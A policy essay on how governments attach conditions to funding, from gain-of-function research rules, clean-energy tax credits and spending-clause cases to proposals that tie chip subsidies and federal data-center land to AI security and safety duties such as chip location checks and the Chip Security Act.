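Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties, and some of it could make a pathogen more dangerous. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with a review process in 2017.

The best-known enforcement case involved EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had told EcoHealth to stop work and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had not reported such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. EcoHealth also filed a report due in 2019 almost two years late. The government suspended its funding in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the missed deadline, the government barred EcoHealth from receiving federal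 money for five years.

Institutions had prepared for a stricter policy due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Officials released the replacement on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late. Until then, researchers faced a ban with no finished policy defining its limits.

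*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research or certain research abroad. Earlier rules relied on a short list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on an experiment's possible consequences (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Judging consequences covers more experiments than a list does, but it is harder to check and leaves more room for dispute. The policy also calls for monitoring dangers from AI (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

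The threatened penalty is larger than before. Under the May 2025 order, an institution that breaks the terms of a life-science grant could lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. The new policy also adds duties for grant recipients to certify compliance, monitor work and report problems, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026). There is no enforcement record yet.

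These conditions don't apply to companies that take no federal money, however dangerous their experiments. Another gap is that the agencies that pay for research also help decide which experiments are too risky. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that biosafety advocates would prefer an independent body, but that creating one would take an act of Congress.

### Tax credits that pay five times as much

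The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress's main clean-energy law, rewards projects that meet labor conditions. A large solar or wind project gets a tax credit of 6 percent of its cost, or 30 percent if its builders pay at least the prevailing local wage and use enough apprentices. For projects begun since 2024, apprentices must do 15 percent of the labor hours. Projects under one megawatt get the full rate without meeting either condition.

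The wage and apprenticeship rules cost developers far less than the extra credit is worth. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million, including $20 million for construction labor, and the rules raise the labor bill by a fifth. Complying would cost $4 million and raise the credit from $6 million to $30 million, so a developer would do it even if it didn't care about the policy's aims.

A developer that underpays its workers can still keep the higher credit by paying them the difference with interest, plus a penalty of $5,000 per worker to the government. The amounts rise if the underpayment was deliberate. The tax authority can therefore punish a mistake without ruining the project. The Commerce Department, by contrast, must reclaim a chipmaker's whole award if the company takes part in forbidden joint research.

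The apprenticeship rule is easier to satisfy. A contractor that asks a registered program for apprentices and gets no reply within five business days counts as having made a good-faith effort, so it may qualify without hiring any. This exception is reasonable where apprentices are scarce, but it means the number of projects claiming the 30 percent credit doesn't show how many apprentices the law trained.

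Tax records are confidential, so the public knows little about enforcement of the wage rules. The rules also last only as long as the credits, which is a stronger limit. In 2025 Congress kept the rules but shortened the wind and solar credits. Projects that start construction after July 4, 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Those that miss the deadline will have no tax reason to follow the wage rules.

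### Highway money and the limits on pressuring states

In 1984 Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21 but left alcohol laws to the states. It passed a law withholding 5 percent of certain federal highway funds in the first year, and 10 percent in later years, from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law and set out the tests for such conditions. The spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly. The condition must relate to the purpose of the money and may not require states to do something unconstitutional. The Court added that a financial inducement could be strong enough to amount to compulsion, but thought this one mild. The threatened loss was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget.

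In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that a condition on federal money to states amounted to compulsion. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused to take part could lose all its existing Medicaid money. That was more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, compared with less than half a percent in the South Dakota case. Seven justices found the threat to existing money unconstitutional, though the government could still withhold the expansion money from a state that refused. The Court declined to say at what point between those two shares a condition becomes compulsion.

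Every state had adopted the drinking age of 21 by 1988, so a small sum of federal money was enough when the change cost state governments little. The effect on traffic deaths is less clear. In *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum (2009) compared states over 30 years and found that any nationwide fall in deaths came from states that had raised the age before the federal government pressed them. Federal transport officials credit the higher age with saving hundreds of lives a year. Even if Miron and Tetelbaum are right, the condition worked as written, because states had to change their laws to keep the money and they did. Congress did not tie the money to enforcement.

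### What the government may ask of private recipients

The ban on compulsion in *NFIB* protects states because the Constitution gives them powers of their own. A company lacks such powers and can usually turn the money down. The closer precedent for private recipients is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), a free speech case.

Congress required groups receiving money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would make it harder to work with sex workers. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. Congress may decide which activities its money pays for and keep recipients from spending that money on other messages, but it may not use the money to control what they say outside the program. The requirement did so because groups had to adopt the government's belief as their own, which they could not do only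 while spending federal money.

Congress has more freedom when a condition concerns conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law under which a whole university could lose federal funds if one part, such as its law school, gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The justices reasoned that Congress could have ordered the access directly, and that giving recruiters a room did not make the school endorse them. The Court would probably judge a duty to lock up equipment or let inspectors in the same way. A duty to declare that a technology is dangerous would look more like the pledge the Court struck down. Required public reports on risk fall in between, since they compel speech but may contain only facts.

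### Federal land for AI data centers

The closest precedent for AI involved land instead of money. On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal sites where companies could build data centers for training the most advanced AI models (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025).

Companies would have paid full market value for the land and covered all their project costs, so the benefit to them was speed rather than a subsidy in the usual sense. Officials were to choose winners by June 30, 2025 and aim to issue every construction permit by the end of that year, with data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

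In return, officials were to write security and safety terms into the leases, as far as the law allowed. Companies would have had to follow technical standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and model weights. Each owner or operator would have signed an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body within NIST, to help it study the risks of models developed, run or stored at the site. Companies would also have reported their investors and excluded any that officials considered a security risk. Another term would have supported subsidized fabs by requiring AI developers with data centers on the land to buy a suitable share of American-made leading-edge logic chips or prepare to use them.

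The evaluation term required a company to cooperate with testing, but not to fix a problem or delay a release if a model performed badly. It also covered only models with some connection to the site, so a company could have trained a riskier model elsewhere. The NIH rules for recombinant DNA close this kind of gap by covering the whole institution. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, so the term would have changed little for them. It could have mattered more for developers without such agreements, or if a company later wanted to withdraw from one.

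President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, apparently before any company had signed a lease under its terms. The Energy Department had listed 16 possible sites that April, but it chose four of them only on July 24, the day after the revocation. Its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) describes the invitations to developers as still to come.

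Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), also offers federal land. It adds possible loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centers and for suppliers of their parts, including chips, but sets no terms on model testing or the protection of model weights. For military land, it mentions only "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base.

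| Subject | January 2025 order | July 2025 order and later offers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No term in the order |
| Protection of model weights | Government security standards | No term in the order |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hour by hour | On-site power, including natural gas |
| Benefit to the military | Access to models at market rates or better | Backup power for bases, share of computing capacity |

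The newer offers set strict conditions, mostly about electricity. In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine bases and said it would reject any plan for a data center without a power plant (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). The Air Force wants first refusal on a developer's power during an outage. At Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the Army would get a share of each data center's capacity (Bisnow, *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*).

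Officials announced most of these projects before a lease was in place. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the Savannah River Site, chose Amentum to negotiate for a one-gigawatt data center there. This was not a final award, and the project still needed safety and security evaluations (NNSA, 2026). At Paducah in Kentucky, the department picked Brookfield for a $100 billion complex due for completion in 2031, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

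Land alone may not give officials much bargaining power. No company submitted a proposal for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, and the published explanation gives no reason. Where companies do want a site, officials could still negotiate security terms, because the government often keeps inspection rights over projects on its land (Perkins Coie, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, 2026).

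### A classification of conditions

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) counts a requirement as a condition only if it goes beyond what the subsidy directly rewards. If a chipmaker receives a grant for building a fab, building the fab is not a condition, but a requirement to train workers is.

"Industrial Policy with Conditionalities," by Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik, sorts conditions in four ways. The first is the behavior the government wants, which may be affordable access to the product, work toward a public goal, sharing of profits, or reinvestment. The second is whether the terms are the same for everyone or negotiated with each recipient. The third is how the government and the recipient share losses and gains, and the fourth is whether officials can measure compliance and have a plan to do so. Safety has no category of its own, though it could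 count as a public goal. The other three questions also apply to safety conditions.

The table gives some of their cases.

| Program | Recipient's duty | What depended on it | How officials checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans for efficient buildings | Meet an energy standard | Forgiveness of up to 25% of the loan for new buildings, 40% for renovations | Technical certificate and site visits |
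| Scottish leases for offshore wind | Spend at least a quarter of the amount promised for suppliers | The final lease | Comparison with the company's own plan |
| Italian regional subsidies | Meet the targets in the chosen project | Later installments | Ministry checks |
| Oxford and AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine | Make no profit during the pandemic | License and advance purchases | Project managers on both sides |

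Mazzucato and Rodrik suggest two tests of success. The easier one is whether the condition led the recipient to do something it would not have done otherwise, a form of additionality. The harder one is whether the result was worth the public cost. They describe their cases without estimating causal effects, so the table shows how conditions work but not which worked best. They also warn that a long list of detailed demands can stifle innovation, and they prefer a clear goal that lets companies choose the method.

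Some governments go further and let companies choose among several ways to comply. Reid, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, finds this promising but notes that there is little evidence on it yet. Offering this choice for safety duties could be risky if it let a company pick the duty that mattered least for its own products.

### Changed conduct and paperwork

The cases differ most clearly in whether someone other than the recipient could see a violation. Anyone can read a state's drinking law, and an inspector can visit a building, but NIH could not see an adverse event that a researcher did not report. Certificates and plans help when officials can check what they describe, but otherwise they mainly record the recipient's promises.

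Whether a condition can be enforced also depends on when the benefit is given. The German bank forgave part of a loan only after an expert had certified the building, so it could refuse the benefit without taking anything back. EcoHealth, by contrast, already had its money when it missed its deadline. A government that withholds money until its conditions are met can still relent, as the Commerce Department did when it paid Intel early.

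How much money a condition needs behind it depends on the cost of complying. Less than half a percent of a state's budget was enough to change a drinking law, but a safety rule that delayed a profitable product by six months might need a much larger reward. For conditions that companies dislike, the five-to-one energy credit is therefore a better model than a small grant, if the government can afford it.

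A new government can undo even a well-designed condition. Congress wrote the drinking age and the wage rules into law, and both outlasted the presidents who signed them. The pathogen rules and the data center terms rested on presidential policy, and the next president replaced both. He replaced the pathogen rules the day before new ones took effect, and the data center terms before anyone had signed a lease.

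## Proposals to tie chip subsidies to AI safety or security

Governments have mainly used conditions on chip subsidies to influence where companies build, whom they work with and how they treat workers. Some researchers and lawmakers now want companies to accept requirements that concern AI directly. Security requirements would have them protect chips, plants, data centers or model weights from theft, diversion or tampering. Safety requirements would have them test AI models for dangerous behavior and limit the harm. Few of the proposals offer a chip subsidy in return. Most rely on export rules or offer faster permits or access to foreign markets, so they are more useful for deciding what a subsidy condition could contain than for predicting whether a chipmaker would accept it.

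### Inspections and records at chip plants

Manufacturers receive most chip subsidies, so duties on fabs are the easiest to write into grant contracts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections, which could confirm that a fab makes only approved designs or stays under an agreed production limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register in which chipmakers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales.

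Both papers' proposals are meant for international agreements, but a grant contract could easily include similar duties. The US Commerce Department already ties payments to milestones such as wafer production, and Intel's 2024 contract let auditors inspect its projects and records. A duty to report how many AI processors a plant makes, and for whom, would go only a little further. Officials would then know where the processors were made, but not who ends up using them.

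### Checks built into chips

A chip designer can do more than a fab because it decides what functions the chip has. The best-known proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two kinds of check. In verification, a protected area of the chip confirms a claim about how someone is using it, such as how much computation a training run took, without revealing the user's data. With an operating license, a security module stops the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a digital key. If smugglers moved a chip to China, the regulator could let its key expire.

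Checking a chip's location is simpler. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a method in which a server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers over fiber within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive early. However, anyone who extracted the secret code the chip uses to sign its answers could reply from an approved site while the chip ran somewhere else.

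CNAS points out that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the needed features. Apple, for example, uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones. But companies didn't design these features to resist a well-funded owner who can take the chip apart. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this. They could start with software updates for exported chips, then make chips that reveal tampering to an inspector, and eventually make chips that resist tampering.

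More ambitious checks are further from deployment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters for computation and proof of how a developer trained a model, were among the least mature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead names adoption as the main obstacle, because companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would have to take part before any law required it. Adoption is probably the main obstacle for location checks, while meters for computation still need engineering.

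CNAS suggests encouraging designers to build in the required features by promising them access to foreign markets, which would cost the government no money. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also suggests research funding and requirements for chips that governments buy, but warns that there are often no suitable standards for parts such as tamper protection. A contract can't require a company to meet a standard that doesn't exist, so chip research money might achieve more at this stage if it paid for writing the standards, and for experts to try to break the prototypes, than if it came with conditions on fabs.

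### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would turn some of these ideas into law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to a banned country.

The mechanism need not be in the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, allows on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, location checks by signal, or other methods that Commerce chooses. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if Commerce chose audits, the March version would require only "periodic" ones, which could give the inspected company time to move incriminating items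 before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at short notice.

Opponents fear that any mandatory mechanism will weaken the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a section of the Senate bill, which told officials to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work, could lead to kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for limits on where a chip will run. If so, the act would allow location checks but could not require the operating licenses that CNAS describes.

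The industry has also disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster is the only source for this claim, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

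The act is now part of the annual US defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A senior House Republican released the final text on December 8, 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The bill was not yet law on December 9. It also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class accelerators to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

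The Chip Security Act imposes its duties through export law and pays companies nothing. It covers chips abroad, so it would not affect an American developer training models in Texas, and it contains no safety requirement. It could still make a later subsidy condition easier to write, because once designers have built location checks for exported chips, a government could ask for the same checks on chips used domestically.

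### Security in return for faster permits

Other proposals would place requirements on data centers and AI developers. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, proposes regions where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for groups of AI data centers using at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the companies that build, run and use the data centers would have to protect them against foreign state hackers and meet federal standards for sensitive data. Government teams would screen staff and test security by trying to break in.

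IFP argues that developers spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and a company that spends enough to stop Chinese state hackers may fall behind. It says help with energy would make the spending worthwhile. As precedents, IFP cites the CHIPS Act and a 2009 program that required every recipient of electricity grid money to have a cybersecurity plan.

IFP's plan would impose requirements directly on AI developers, but only to prevent theft. A developer could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model. The government could also make model testing a condition of the deal, as President Biden's 2025 order on federal land would have done.

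*AI data centres in Europe*, by the Centre for Future Generations, proposes similar zones for the EU. Governments would decide on permits within 180 days, and data centers would meet one of three levels of security, from basic protection for commercial work to defenses against foreign intelligence agencies. The EU would also help pay for location checks on AI chips, in the hope that the United States would then give all EU members equal access to the chips.

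Since 2025 the US government has offered faster data center construction without most of the proposed security requirements. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes a policy of faster permits and access to federal land, under which technology companies pay for their own power and grid connections. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for high-security data centers, but for the military and intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025).

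| Who has the duty | Duty | Source of leverage | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | Inspections and records of output | International agreement | *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Chip designer | Checks built into chips | Access to export markets | CNAS |
| Chip exporter | Proof that chips stay where they should | Export law | Chip Security Act |
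| Data center and AI developer | Protection against state hackers | Faster permits and help with energy | IFP |
| Data center | One of three security levels | Permits within 180 days | CFG |

### Why safety duties are hard to pass down

A chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. TSMC makes the processor for Nvidia, Nvidia sells the accelerator to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents it to a developer. The government pays TSMC and would have a contract only with TSMC, but a safety requirement concerns the developer. For the requirement to reach the developer, the grant would have to require TSMC to sell only to designers that accept a safety clause. The designers would then have to impose the clause on cloud companies, which would impose it on developers.

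Each seller in this chain would police its own customers. A cloud company that cut off a large developer for skipping a test would lose the income, while the public would get most of the benefit. TSMC would be responsible for conduct three sales away that it could not see. If it could lose its whole grant over a distant developer's mistake, it would probably refuse the clause or ask for one too weak to matter.

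The clause would also need to cover the right chips. The Arizona fab makes phone processors as well as AI accelerators, and Nvidia can order the same accelerators from Taiwan. If the condition covered only chips from the subsidized plant, designers would have a reason to place their AI orders elsewhere. It could instead cover all of TSMC's fabs, much as the limit on expansion in China applies to a recipient's whole corporate group. That would close the gap but place a much heavier burden on the company.

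Security requirements fit the chip supply chain better than safety requirements because every company in it physically handles what needs protecting. A fab can guard its wafers, a designer can add a location check to its chips, and a data center can control who enters. Inspectors can test each of these measures without following the chip to its final user. The measures also help protect the companies' own trade secrets from theft. The CHIPS Act already has security terms that officials could extend, but it has no safety terms for AI models.

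Neither a fab nor a chip can detect whether a model is dangerous, because the same training run might produce a harmless translation tool or a model skilled at hacking. At most, hardware could show how much compute or which data a developer had used, and officials could then decide which models need testing. An operating license could go further by disabling a developer's chips if the developer refused to test its models. This would replace the chain of contracts with a single rule that stays with the chip.

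*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that chips able to detect malicious use would have a government-mandated security weakness, or even a back door for surveillance. It predicts that some users would turn to an underground market. CNAS replies that verification can protect users' data and needs no secret monitoring. That may be true of a well-made chip, but a license that lets a regulator stop a chip would be a valuable target for hackers.

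### How much leverage the money gives

A company will accept a condition only if complying costs less than the subsidy is worth. Samsung's award was 12.8 percent of its planned $37 billion investment, or about $4.7 billion. At the 4 percent that the Commerce Secretary preferred in 2025, it would have been at most $1.5 billion.

Even the smaller sum would cover many security duties. Employing 500 engineers on tamper protection for four years, at $500,000 each per year, would cost $1 billion. Testing a model is also cheap. A month on 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators would cost about $50 million at November 2026 rental prices. Delaying a model's release can cost much more than testing it. A developer that expected a new model to bring in $500 million a month would lose that much for each month of delay, and might also lose customers to a rival.

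The subsidies go to the wrong companies for these duties. Nvidia would have to design the checks, but it owns no fabs and so gets no grant to build one. At a profit of $15,000 per accelerator, a cautious guess, Nvidia would earn as much as Samsung's whole award from less than three weeks of its 2026 output. A grant of that size would give Nvidia little reason to accept a rule that drove away customers.

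TSMC has more to lose, depending on how much the condition covers. Its grant is worth about $6.6 billion. If each advanced wafer sells for $20,000, half of it profit, and Nvidia takes a third of the Arizona fab's output, or 60,000 to 120,000 wafers a year, TSMC would make $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year on those wafers. The grant equals at least five years of that profit. But the four largest accelerator designers used about 400,000 such wafers in 2025 across all of TSMC's fabs, and the grant equals less than two years of the profit on those. TSMC could therefore afford to give up Arizona's AI orders to keep the grant, but probably not all its AI orders.

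It is also late to add safety terms to the grants. Commerce had promised most of the CHIPS Act money by January 2025, so it could add terms to those contracts only if the companies agreed. The 35 percent tax credit is worth more, up to $13 billion for Samsung's project, but Congress set its conditions by law and Commerce can't change them. The bill to extend the credit would be a natural place for new terms. If Congress also expanded the credit to cover AI data centers, as OpenAI has requested, developers and cloud companies would receive the subsidy themselves, and a safety clause could apply to them directly instead of through chipmakers.

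A permit that brings power a few months sooner could be worth more to a developer than any grant a chip program is likely to offer. IFP puts the cost of a data center at about $11,250 a year for each H100 accelerator, of which electricity is only about 5 percent. Five gigawatts would run about 5.7 million H100s at peak use, allowing for cooling and other overhead. If those chips sat idle for lack of power, they would lose about $5.4 billion in value every month, more than Samsung's entire award. This is an upper limit, because developers wouldn't buy every chip before the power was ready.

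### Objections and their replies

Critics of such conditions worry most about delays. Security work need not take much time, because designers could develop the checks during the several years it takes to build fabs. It may also protect the American lead, since a rival that steals a model gets the result of years of work. Safety testing is a harder case, because a rule for every American developer would leave their ranking unchanged but give Chinese developers time to catch up. Public estimates put the best Chinese models two to seven months behind, so a rule that delayed releases by a month would use up between one-seventh and one-half of that lead.

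Conditions could also reduce sales. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an industry group warns that a tracking mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the government and push foreign customers toward other suppliers. The concern is serious over ten years, but few buyers could switch soon because Huawei can't meet demand even within China.

Another objection is that rivals won't copy the terms. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It was responding to restrictions aimed at China, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal terms. Security requirements are worth having even if no rival adopts them, because they protect the country that imposes them. Safety requirements are worth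 less if only one country adopts them. They reduce the danger from that country's models but cost it time, and a rival's model could still cause a disaster.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* offers a way around this. If governments allowed exports only of chips with built-in safety controls, even hostile buyers would have to work within them. But the plan works only if buyers have no good alternative and the exporter keeps selling. The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of the chips that could carry the controls, so the exporter could not set terms for how those buyers use them.

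Firms might also refuse the money. The newsletter ChinaTalk observed that foreign companies and governments welcomed American chip grants but were much harder to persuade to restrict their dealings with China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all accepted the restrictions, and leading chipmakers asked for far more money than the Commerce Department had to give. But those restrictions affected plants the companies might never build. A clause that affected their largest customers would be harder to accept, and a chipmaker that disliked it could turn down the grant and still claim the tax credit.

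I find the last objection, that governments waive terms under pressure, the most convincing. Commerce dropped Intel's milestones, and chip designers have influence too. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure from the defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The 2026 measures advanced after Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about his relationship with a former executive of a customer under investigation for smuggling. A rule that depends on a scandal to pass may be hard to defend once the scandal fades. A former White House official also told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the MATCH Act.

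The best reply is to make the terms hard to waive. Congress can write them into law, which is why most of the surviving conditions in Intel's case survived. Officials can also withhold the benefit until a company has complied. Checks built into chips offer some protection too, because a new administration can stop using them but can't remove them from chips already sold.

### Matching conditions between blocs

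If the United States and China each made their chipmakers accept the same duties, neither would have to fear losing ground by being careful. Both would need to agree on what the duties mean and be able to see whether the other enforced them. Even allies struggle with definitions. The EU's 2023 Chips Act promotes "trusted, secure and green chips", but CSIS's *Trusted Chips* notes that trusted chips still lack a clear definition.

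To begin verification, each side would need to know which fabs could make accelerators, how many they made and where the chips went. Subsidy programs could help, because recipients already report their progress to the government that pays them. But the US government keeps confidential the records that companies submit, and neither government would readily let the other's inspectors into a leading-edge fab. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant is running, but not which chips it is making.

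An agreement about safety would also require each side to tell whether the other's chips were doing training or ordinary work. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such checks must withstand attacks by governments, and that current prototypes fall short. A state that wanted to cheat would own the chips, the fab that made them and the data center. Location checks would help little, since each side would be worried about chips that were where they should be.

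When CNAS wrote in January 2024, a few allied countries controlled the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so only they would have had to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* builds on this with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which the chip-making countries would all require built-in security features. Such an agreement could still cover most of the world's accelerators, but not the 1.5 million that Huawei expected to ship in 2026. For conditions to match across blocs, China would have to put equivalent checks in Huawei's chips and let outsiders confirm that they work.

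Chip subsidies also make verification harder. *The Closing Window* calls the concentration of chip-making an asset that governments should preserve, since inspectors would have fewer plants to watch. But governments use subsidies to spread fabs across more countries and, as with Japan's Rapidus, to create new producers. A new TSMC plant in Arizona adds a site to inspect, though inspectors could work from a known company's records. A new Chinese producer would be harder to inspect because China might never admit inspectors.

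Existing chips are less of an obstacle than they seem, because their share of AI compute would shrink quickly. The computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued and every new chip had a reliable check, older chips would provide half of all AI compute after nine months and about 6 percent after three years, even if none of them wore out. But they would still provide as much compute as all the AI chips that existed when the rule began, enough to retrain the most capable models of that time.
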